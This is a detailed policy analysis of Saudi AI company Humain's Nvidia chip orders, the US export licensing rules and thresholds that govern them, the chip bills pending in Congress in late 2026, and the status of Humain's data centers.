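The Japanese rate is probably so much higher than Humain's for the same generation of chip because the companies differ in how much of the cooling and reserve they include. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) reports that the Japanese site has 382 racks, so its 140 MW comes to about 366 kilowatts per rack. Humain's figure is about 240 if it buys the same 72-GPU racks, and identical racks shouldn't differ that much. Nvidia described the 140 MW as "data center capacity", which sounds like the whole building, while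 Humain's 84 MW is "AI computing capacity", which may leave out the cooling and the reserve. On the Japanese basis, Humain's 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would need about 107 MW instead of 70.

This might also clear up the confusion over Humain's 2030 target, which was 1.9 GW of computing capacity in September and 3 GW of data center capacity in November. The second number is about 1.6 times the first, and the Japanese rate is about 1.5 times Humain's. Humain may not have raised its target, but instead started counting the capacity of whole buildings rather than just the computers in them. This is a guess based on two ratios, and Humain hasn't confirmed it.

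The May 2025 deal seemed to imply less than 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, about half the Vera Rubin rate, possibly because of how the companies counted GPUs. A Rubin chip contains two large pieces of silicon in one package, and in early 2025 Nvidia planned to count each piece as a GPU. It later went back to counting the whole package as one. If the companies were counting pieces of silicon for the later years of the plan, the May projection could be consistent with the October deal.

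### What has arrived and what is running

Amin announced on 29 December 2025 that Humain's first shipment of Nvidia chips had arrived. His post, as quoted in Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025), gave neither the number nor the model. He said his team would have everything running before the new year, three days later. Installing 250 racks of GB300s would take longer than that, so the shipment was presumably a small part of the 18,000, or something else.

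The first firm number for running chips came eight months later, when Humain launched its cloud service at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, with the 1.1 MW of HGX B300 systems. At 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, that is about 470 GPUs, or roughly 60 servers. It is also about a quarter of one percent of the 467 MW that Hancock reported for all Saudi data centers in early 2026. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) also reported the service as live. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for regulatory inspections, fraud detection and business registration, so at least some of the kingdom's Nvidia chips are doing the domestic work the government wanted.

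Humain said that customers were already using more than 90% of the cluster. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* took this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply, but noted that the cluster was a small fraction of what Humain has committed to build. The 90% figure is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that Humain could fill 6,000 GPUs, let alone 600,000, because a ministry and a handful of companies could fill 470.

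Neither company appears to have published how many of the 18,000 GB300s have reached Saudi Arabia or how many are running. The cluster in Humain's cloud uses the eight-GPU boards, so it doesn't seem to be part of that order. Its 1.1 MW is a minimum, because Humain could be running other Nvidia chips that it hasn't described. TelecomTV reported that Humain has deployed several facilities with equipment from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. But all 18,000 chips would need about 42 MW at the B300 rate, and Humain launched its 1.1 MW cluster at a major conference, so it would probably have announced one nearly 40 times as large.

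| Announcement | Announced | Licensed | Contracted | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips | None at first; the authorization of November 2025 was large enough for the 18,000 | SemiAnalysis reported an order for the 18,000; terms not public | A first shipment in December 2025, number and model not public; may not be from the 18,000 | No public figure for the 18,000 |
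| November 2025 | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain | No public contract for the total | No public total | 1.1 MW of B300 systems in September 2026, about 470 chips; Humain has not said which plan they belong to |
| October 2026 | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | Not stated | Vera Rubin projects awaiting final agreements; B300 phase not stated | No public figure | No public figure; B300 deployment due to start by the end of December 2026 |

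The 6,000 B300 chips are the part of the October deal closest to operation. Once they are all running, Humain's Nvidia cloud will have about 15 MW of capacity, nearly 14 times what it had in September but only 3% of the 500 MW that the two companies projected in May 2025.

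## How US export licenses decide which chips reach Saudi Arabia

The 6,000 B300 chips in Humain's October 2026 deal need an export license to reach Saudi Arabia, either under the US Commerce Department's November 2025 authorization or under a new one. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant the license. Any batch of advanced chips for the kingdom goes through the same steps, and US officials can stop it at several of them, including after it arrives.

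### From the factory to the application

Most of Nvidia's chips, and many of the servers that contain them, are made in Taiwan. A server bound for Riyadh may never pass through the United States, but US export law still applies to it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nvidia therefore has to check shipments in Taiwan against US rules. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach for AI chips when it rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

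The exporter begins by classifying the chip. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. Each step counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Chipmakers already count both operations in the speeds they advertise, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly offsets this.

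Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest resulting TPP score counts. Chipmakers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip some of the zeros in the data, but BIS uses the lower "dense" speeds. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU HGX B300 board at 108,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That is 13,500 trillion per GPU, for a TPP of 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. On 8-bit numbers, each GPU performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, so the 4-bit score counts.

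BIS set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that have high performance for their size. The B300's TPP is more than 11 times the main threshold. Humain could avoid the controls by buying much weaker chips, but those would be too slow for its plans.

Next the exporter looks at the destination. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, a list the US government drew up over missile technology. A chip as powerful as the B300 needs a license to go to a country on that list, unless the country is also on one of the lists of close US partners. The exporter also needs a license, wherever the chips are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country in group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund and Aramco, so that rule doesn't apply to it. Shipping to Saudi Arabia is still enough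 to require a license, but it doesn't determine whether BIS will grant one.

The exporter, which may be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor, then applies to BIS online. The application must identify the buyer, the final user and any company that handles the goods on the way, and state the quantity, value and purpose of the chips. BIS can return an incomplete application without deciding it. Humain can announce 50 MW for an unnamed US customer, but the exporter must name that customer to BIS if the customer will be the final user of the chips.

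### Review, conditions and delivery

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application, under a procedure that dates from a 1995 executive order. BIS has nine days to decide the case or refer it to them, and they then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If the agencies disagree, the case can go up through two committees to cabinet officials and finally to the president.

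The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but that limit doesn't count time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant, a check on the buyer or assurances from a foreign government. Officials who have doubts about a shipment can therefore delay it for a long time without recommending a denial.

For orders as large as Humain's, the decision is also political. The Commerce Department authorized Humain's chips six months after the company's first deal with Nvidia, and one day after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman met President Trump at the White House. The timing seems deliberate, although the application date isn't public, so it is unclear how much of the six months was spent on review.

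The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to an export license. It often keeps them private, but it has published some for sales to China. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications to sell chips to China with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, if the exporter met certain conditions, including checks on the customer and screening of remote users. BIS may well have set similar conditions for Humain, since who ends up using the chips is a concern in both cases.

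Once BIS grants the license, the exporter can ship until it reaches the licensed quantity or the license expires, usually after four years. But BIS can change, suspend or revoke a license without notice, and a new rule can apply to goods already in transit. The November 2026 rule gives some of these shipments a 30-day grace period, with conditions.

After delivery, US officials can visit the site to confirm that the chips are there and that the buyer is using them as the license allows. If a foreign government keeps blocking these visits, BIS can put the buyer on a public list that makes exporters more cautious, and later on the Entity List, which would cut the buyer off from most controlled American technology. Like Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed, these inspections can't show who is using the chips remotely. To find out, officials need the operator's customer records, and the accuracy of those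 records depends on how well the operator checks its customers.

### How Saudi Arabia came to need a license

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the license requirement to many other countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips through them. The 2023 rule applied to country groups D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 and D:5, which together include Saudi Arabia.

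In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule introduced a worldwide license requirement and sorted countries into three tiers. The closest US allies were in the top tier, Macau and the D:5 countries were in the bottom tier, and Saudi Arabia was in the middle tier with all other countries.

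Each country in the middle tier had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could double this by giving the US government certain assurances. But the basic quota would have covered only about 13,000 of the GB300 chips that Humain wanted. Nvidia rates the GB300 at 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, slightly higher than the B300, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. Humain's first supercomputer, with 18,000 GB300s, would have exceeded the basic quota for the whole country, although vetted companies could apply for a larger allowance of their own.

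The quota never applied because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia and Humain announced their first deal the same day. The Trump administration promised a replacement, but the old rule remained in the regulations for the next 18 months, and Morrison Foerster noted that it was unclear which parts were still valid. Saudi buyers still needed licenses during that time, and Humain was waiting for US approval in August 2025.

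The November 2026 rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. For Saudi Arabia, this changed the legal basis of the requirement more than its practical effect.

### The authorization for 35,000 chips

The Commerce Department authorized exports to Humain and to G42, the Emirati AI company, on 19 November 2025. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives both companies approval to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". It doesn't include the word "each", so the limit could in theory be a shared total. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported for Bloomberg that the limit was for each company. Pietsch relied on an emailed statement from the department, so the report may not be independent confirmation, but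 a per-company limit is the more natural reading because the department didn't say how a shared total would be split.

Humain would need about 17 authorizations of 35,000 chips each to reach 600,000. In the Middle East Institute memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), Mohammed Soliman called the number authorized modest, since a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would supply a data center of about 70 MW. Soliman thought the approval mattered more as a precedent, because it created a legal mechanism for much larger exports. That may be true, but BIS has since chosen a different mechanism for the UAE.

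The word "equivalent" lets Humain buy other chips in place of GB300s, but the department hasn't published how many of another chip count as one GB300. If it counts chips one for one, the 27,000 in the October 2026 deal would fit within the limit by themselves. If the 18,000 GB300s from the first deal also count, the total would be 45,000, which is over the limit.

If the department uses TPP instead, the limit is 35,000 × 60,000, or 2.1 billion, nearly three times the basic quota all of Saudi Arabia would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule. But Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at about 35,000 trillion operations per second for training with 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 140,000. The limit would then cover about 15,000 Rubin chips, fewer than the roughly 21,000 in the October deal.

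By either method, Humain's announced orders seem too large for this one authorization. The US customer in the October deal, which accounts for about 15,000 of the Rubin chips, may have its own license. Otherwise Humain will probably need another license before the Vera Rubin systems are due in mid-2027.

The approvals depend on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department didn't publish. The requirements may not have been final, because BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them when the department announced the approvals. Soliman urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to invest in. He also wanted a fixed timeline between approval and delivery, because chips lose value quickly.

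Humain's first shipment of Nvidia chips arrived only 40 days after the authorization. If the shipment came under that authorization, Humain had by then met enough of the requirements to receive some chips.

Neither the Commerce Department nor Humain seems to have announced another Saudi license since the approvals of November 2025. This is weak evidence that none has been granted, because US law keeps most information about individual licenses confidential. The department chose to announce the November approvals, which coincided with a state visit, and it could have granted others since without announcing them.

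### What the UAE got in July 2026

Until July 2026, the UAE was in group D:4 alongside Saudi Arabia. On 10 July, BIS removed it from groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, a list of close US partners, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Ata reported in *Major US boost for UAE* (Gulf News, 2026) that the UAE was the first Arab country to get that status. Saudi Arabia still didn't have it in September, and there has been no sign of a Saudi equivalent since.

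Under the change, only the Emirati government and companies that BIS has approved can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license. Freifeld, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, reported for Reuters that the easing would create revenue opportunities for American companies, and linked it to the UAE's growing role in US strategy toward Iran. The easing was therefore partly a reward for an ally, and Saudi Arabia can't earn the same treatment just by running secure data centers.

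In return, the UAE also promised to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. The promise was part of an AI framework that the two countries signed in May 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) tied the change to that framework when announcing it. Saudi Arabia has an AI partnership with the US government too, and Humain plans to put some of its 600,000 Nvidia chips in American data centers. Those plans might help Saudi Arabia get a similar deal, but this is still speculation.

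An approved Emirati company can take delivery as soon as Nvidia has the chips. Humain also has to wait for a BIS license and persuade lenders and customers to accept that uncertainty.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its new chip rule on 15 November 2026, three days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, although lawyers had been expecting it for some time. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means companies must already obey it while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency credited the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, with writing the rule. BIS normally writes its own rules, so Humain may now have to convince people beyond the Commerce Department's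 licensing staff.

In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored the license requirement for sending chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added a requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which it described as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other senior officials.

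Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a license for the five added countries if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS describes this exclusion only for those five, and Morrison Foerster reads it the same way, so American-owned sites in Saudi Arabia don't seem to get any exclusion. Amazon could send GB300s to a data center of its own in Malaysia by having the exporter file reports, even though BIS considers Malaysia a diversion risk. But the exporter would need a license to send them to the AI Zone that Amazon is planning with Humain in Riyadh.

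The larger change concerns the remote use of chips. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). US export controls therefore didn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country even if it wasn't allowed to buy them. Morrison Foerster warned that BIS now makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements like this, so operators that relied on the old position may face some legal risk.

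Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule applies to data centers anywhere, including in the UAE and other countries with A:5 status. BIS will consider applications case by case.

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese for this purpose.

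The rule also applies after the chips arrive. If a data center has no large Chinese customers when it receives its chips but later takes some on, its owner or operator needs a license at that point. Data centers that were already above the limit before the rule was issued have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license. BIS says those that continue without one will face future export restrictions.

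BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one facility. Cloud companies connect their sites for these purposes. The firm suggested that operators consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese companies separate. It also singled out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for comments to BIS.

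### How few chips reach the limit

One B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so at most 222 of them stay below the limit of 12 million. Those chips would fit in 28 servers and use about half a megawatt at the rate in Humain's October deal.

The same calculation for other Nvidia chips uses the dense speed at whichever bit length gives the highest score:

| GPU | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
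|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 201 |
| Rubin | About 35,000 (4-bit) | About 140,000 | About 86 |

Exactly 200 GB300s come to 12,000,000, which may be how the government chose the number. The limit is fixed, so it will allow fewer chips as they improve. A Chinese customer could rent nearly three 72-GPU racks of GB300s without triggering the requirement, but only one rack of Vera Rubin.

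For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so that cluster had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. A Chinese developer could still use 222 B300s for work such as running a model for customers or training a small one, but training a leading model on them would take a very long time.

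### A Saudi cloud with Chinese customers

In September 2026 Humain had about 470 B300s running in its cloud. If those were all its chips, it could have rented nearly half of them to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit of 222. With 6,000 more, 222 chips would be less than 4% of the total. The limit doesn't rise with the size of the cloud, so as Humain grows, Chinese companies can only be minor customers unless Humain gets a license to serve them.

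It is less clear whether the limit applies to all of a cloud's Chinese customers combined or to each one separately. Morrison Foerster describes it as a total for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, while Wiley Rein describes it as computing power that a data center provides to "an entity" based there. If the limit applies to the total, ten Chinese customers with 30 B300s each would put Humain over it. A cautious operator would count customers together until BIS clarifies the rule.

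The rule adds less for new shipments to Saudi Arabia than it does elsewhere, because the exporter needs a license anyway and BIS can already ask who the customers will be. It mainly affects chips already in the country. Humain's existing license may also have stricter conditions than the rule. BIS may have barred the company from serving Chinese customers at all, in which case the 12,000,000 limit would make no difference to chips under that license. The conditions are secret, so a Chinese company that wants to rent from Humain can't check them itself.

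The rule is about who uses the computing power, and where the AI model was developed doesn't seem to matter. Aramco can presumably run a DeepSeek model on chips in Saudi Arabia for its own staff, because the user is a Saudi company. The same chips would count toward the limit if DeepSeek rented them, even through a reseller in another country, because the rule covers indirect access. The suspicions about Megaspeed show how hard it can be to tell who is behind a cloud company.

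BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social networks use to choose which products or videos to show people. A Chinese retailer could use a large number of Saudi chips to recommend clothes. But the same GPUs can train a language model, and a cloud operator normally has little reason to check what its customers run. To rely on this exception, Humain would need some way to do so, which other customers may not like.

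The US government has limited power to inspect a data center in Riyadh if the operator doesn't cooperate, but Humain needs new chips every year, and BIS can refuse to license them. The Commerce Department has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion of the rule may face restrictions on US imports from their countries, tighter chip licensing or a lower export status. Saudi Arabia still hopes to have its status raised.

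## The chip bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills meant to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. A law would be harder to undo than the Commerce Department's November chip rule, which the department can withdraw as easily as it issued it. Only the Chip Security Act would directly affect Humain's orders.

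Lawmakers wrote all three bills before the scandal at Nvidia. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025 and the House version of the AI Overwatch Act from December 2025. By July 2026, all three were on their way into the Senate's annual defense bill. Hancock reported that the turmoil at Nvidia gave the bills' supporters new arguments.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the bills as they stood on 4 December. Details may differ in the final text, which negotiators had not yet released.

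| Bill | What it would require | Who would have to act | Where the chips or machines are going |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months; a 30-day window for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips | Chip exporters and the Commerce Department | China and other "countries of concern" |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips | Chip exporters, under Commerce Department rules | Any foreign country |
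| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines | Equipment makers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron | China |

### The AI Overwatch Act

Under this bill, Congress would oversee some chip exports much as it oversees arms sales. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January. Before licensing a chip such as Nvidia's H200 for a country of concern, the Commerce Department would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice. During that time, Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The department would have to refuse every application for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's best Blackwells.

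The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to block a sale the president is determined to make. Khawam counted about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the same procedure, none of which blocked a sale. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia, but Trump vetoed them. The notice may matter more than the vote, because it makes a sale public before it is final.

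The ban on Blackwells would leave current policy unchanged for now, except that President Trump could no longer lift the ban as part of a deal with Beijing. According to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the bill affirms Trump's existing ban on sending the most advanced chips to countries of concern and extends it for 18 months.

Saudi Arabia is not among the countries of concern, which Khawam lists as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and any other country in group D:5 that the secretary of state designates. Saudi Arabia is in group D:4. The Senate bill, as published on GovInfo, the US government's document site, uses the country groups as they stood on 1 January 2026, so moving Saudi Arabia into D:5 now would not bring it under the bill. Humain's order for 6,000 B300 chips would go through the Bureau of Industry and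 Security (BIS) as it does today, with no notice to Congress and no vote. If Saudi Arabia were a country of concern, the Commerce Department would have to refuse the order outright. The January version would also have canceled existing licenses for such countries.

The bill could still affect Humain through its customers. Faisal reported that it also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. BIS already limits this under the November rule, but a law would stop a later administration from dropping the limit on its own. It isn't clear whether Congress would keep the BIS threshold, equivalent to 222 B300 chips, or set a stricter one.

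The bill might also make it easier for American companies to send chips to Riyadh. The January version would exempt a "Trusted United States Person" from some license requirements outside the restricted countries, as long as it kept ownership and control of the chips. The term means a cloud company such as Amazon that meets certain security and ownership standards. Amazon could then perhaps equip its planned AI Zone in Riyadh without waiting for a license, while Humain would still need one for its own cloud. The November rule gives American companies no such exemption in Saudi Arabia.

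It is unclear whether this exemption survived the negotiations. In April, FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, still described a fast track for trusted American companies in its summary of the Senate bill. Banks did not list one among the key provisions in July.

The ban probably won't free up chips for other buyers such as Humain. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors not to expect revenue there, according to Faisal, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

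### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would apply to Saudi Arabia because it covers chips going to any foreign country. Under the House Rules Committee (2025) text, the Commerce Department would have to require that chips have a security mechanism that can verify their location before they can be exported. Companies with export licenses would also have to notify the department. The Washington Examiner's editorial supporting the bill, *Pass the Chip Security Act*, described this as a duty to report possible diversion to restricted buyers.

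The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several mechanisms that don't require a tracking device inside the chip, including regular on-site inventories and certification by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Another option is a "ping", in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Riyadh gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the message has traveled at most 2,000 km round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 km. The nearest part of China is about 3,000 km away. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

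A check like this would be a modest burden for Humain and might help it, since proof that its chips are still in Riyadh would ease one of the worries about diversion. But like a site visit, it would not show who was using the chips remotely.

Nvidia may impose something similar before Congress does. According to Faisal, the company announced on 30 November that "neocloud" customers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, and Humain seems to be one. If so, it will have tracking software on its Nvidia chips whether or not the bill passes.

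The bill's deadline could affect chips that Humain has already announced. The 2025 text from the House Rules Committee gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, while Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, lists 180 days. If the bill becomes law in late December 2026, the 180-day deadline would fall in late June 2027 and the one-year deadline in late December 2027. The B300s would probably ship before either date, as would the Vera Rubin systems for Humain's US customer, which are due in June 2027. The Vera Rubin systems for Humain's own cloud are due in July or August, so some of them could need the mechanism under the 180-day deadline.

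Legis1 counted 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats supporting the bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0. The committee voted in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

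### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would not affect Humain's order, because it covers chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron make some of the most important of these machines. The bill would restrict what they can sell to China and give US partners 150 days to align their own export controls. Negotiators softened the maintenance provision, so ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

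Humain buys finished chips, so the bill would not change its application to BIS. Over several years the bill could have a small effect, because Chinese chipmakers with fewer machines would have fewer chips to sell to countries like Saudi Arabia. Beijing objected to all three measures in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

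### Why the sponsors want the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets funding levels and legal authorities for the US military. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A standalone chip bill needs floor time in both houses, and its opponents can stop it by keeping it off the schedule. If the bill is included in the NDAA, it passes unless someone removes it, and few members want to vote against the whole military budget over one provision. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, noted that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has happened through the NDAA.

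The NDAA isn't a guaranteed route, though. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. The 2026 defense bill has also been unusually contentious. In July the House passed its $1.15 trillion version by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate version because of its cost and the war with Iran.

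The chip bills were in a much stronger position by December than the GAIN AI Act had been. In July, their sponsors had places for them in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by senior senators, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office. House and Senate leaders later agreed to put all three in the final bill. On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted Politico as saying this was the first time Scott had signaled support.

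On 4 December all three bills were part of the negotiated package, but none was law yet. Both houses still had to pass the final bill. Trump could then sign it, let it become law without his signature, or veto it, as he did with the defense bill in December 2020, when Congress overrode the veto.

### Supporters and opponents

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass the bills in the week Huang resigned. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, called for chip controls in the defense bill. Moolenaar already supported such controls before the scandal, as an original cosponsor of both the Chip Security Act and the House version of the AI Overwatch Act (FDD Action, 2026; FDD Action, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). The scandal may have influenced Scott, but the only evidence is the timing.

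Supporters believe that a shortage of advanced chips is the main thing holding China back in AI, and that selling it more chips would help its military. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Some AI developers also want tighter controls. Khawam pointed out that these developers compete with Chinese companies that would benefit from American chips, while chipmakers profit from selling to those companies.

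Nvidia has fought the restrictions. Huang publicly opposed the AI Overwatch Act in January, and Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Huang's position has since become unclear. At the Senate hearing, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and that Huang was "now" in favor of it. Two days earlier, Huang had told House members that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America.

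The White House had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July, when they were about to become part of the defense bill. But when somebody on social media called the AI Overwatch Act an assault on presidential authority, David Sacks, the White House AI czar, replied, "Correct." Sacks also argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own.

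After Huang resigned, Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) argued for a defense bill without the chip provisions, to avoid harming the American chip industry. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* added that a congressional veto would push China toward its own suppliers and send a bad signal to allies. The point about allies is most relevant to Riyadh. Humain is planning data centers around years of future deliveries, and once Congress has a procedure for blocking chip sales, it could extend it to Saudi Arabia by changing one definition. However, a published list of countries is more predictable than a licensing office that can change its decisions without notice.

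### How much power Congress has over licenses

An expert whom Hancock quoted said that "Congress has limited direct power here", because the executive branch issues export licenses. That is correct under current law, which lets BIS grant Humain's next license without Congress's approval.

Khawam replies that the executive has this power only because Congress gave it away. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce with foreign nations, and the president controls exports under laws such as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress has taken some of that power back before. In the defense bill for fiscal 1999, it moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concerns about technology reaching China.

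Congress can therefore change the rules for Saudi chips, but the three bills barely use that power. In arms sales, Congress also has informal influence. A senior committee member can put a "hold" on a proposed sale, and the State Department generally waits until the member is satisfied, even without a vote. BIS has no such custom for chips bound for Riyadh, so lawmakers who dislike a Saudi license would have to rely on hearings, letters and pressure on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

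That pressure may increase after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, would probably lead it. The committee oversees export controls, so its chair could demand the secret conditions in Humain's license or call officials to explain how they check the company's customers. Democrats will also write the next defense bill. If Congress drops the chip provisions from the current one and doesn't pass them separately before its term ends on 3 January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

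The change of majority may not matter much for China policy, because both parties already support tighter controls. It could matter more for the Gulf, where restrictions would conflict with Trump's own agreements and Republicans may be less willing to support them. Democrats would still need many Republican votes to override a veto, but they will have a chance to try when the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales nears its end. If the ban starts in late December 2026, it will expire around June 2028, and the same Congress will have to decide whether to renew it and for which countries.

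## The data centers: sites, construction and power

A license lets Humain import chips, but the company can't use them until it has a building with enough power and cooling. Humain has announced many data centers in Saudi Arabia, but by early December 2026 none of the large ones appeared to have opened.

### What is running

By August 2025, Humain had broken ground on its first two centers, one in Riyadh and one in Dammam, on the Gulf coast. According to Bloomberg Law, each would start with up to 100 MW and open in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter ended more than five months ago, and Humain doesn't seem to have announced either opening. The *Humain* entry in Baxtel, an industry directory, lists the Dammam site as under construction, but such directories are often out of date.

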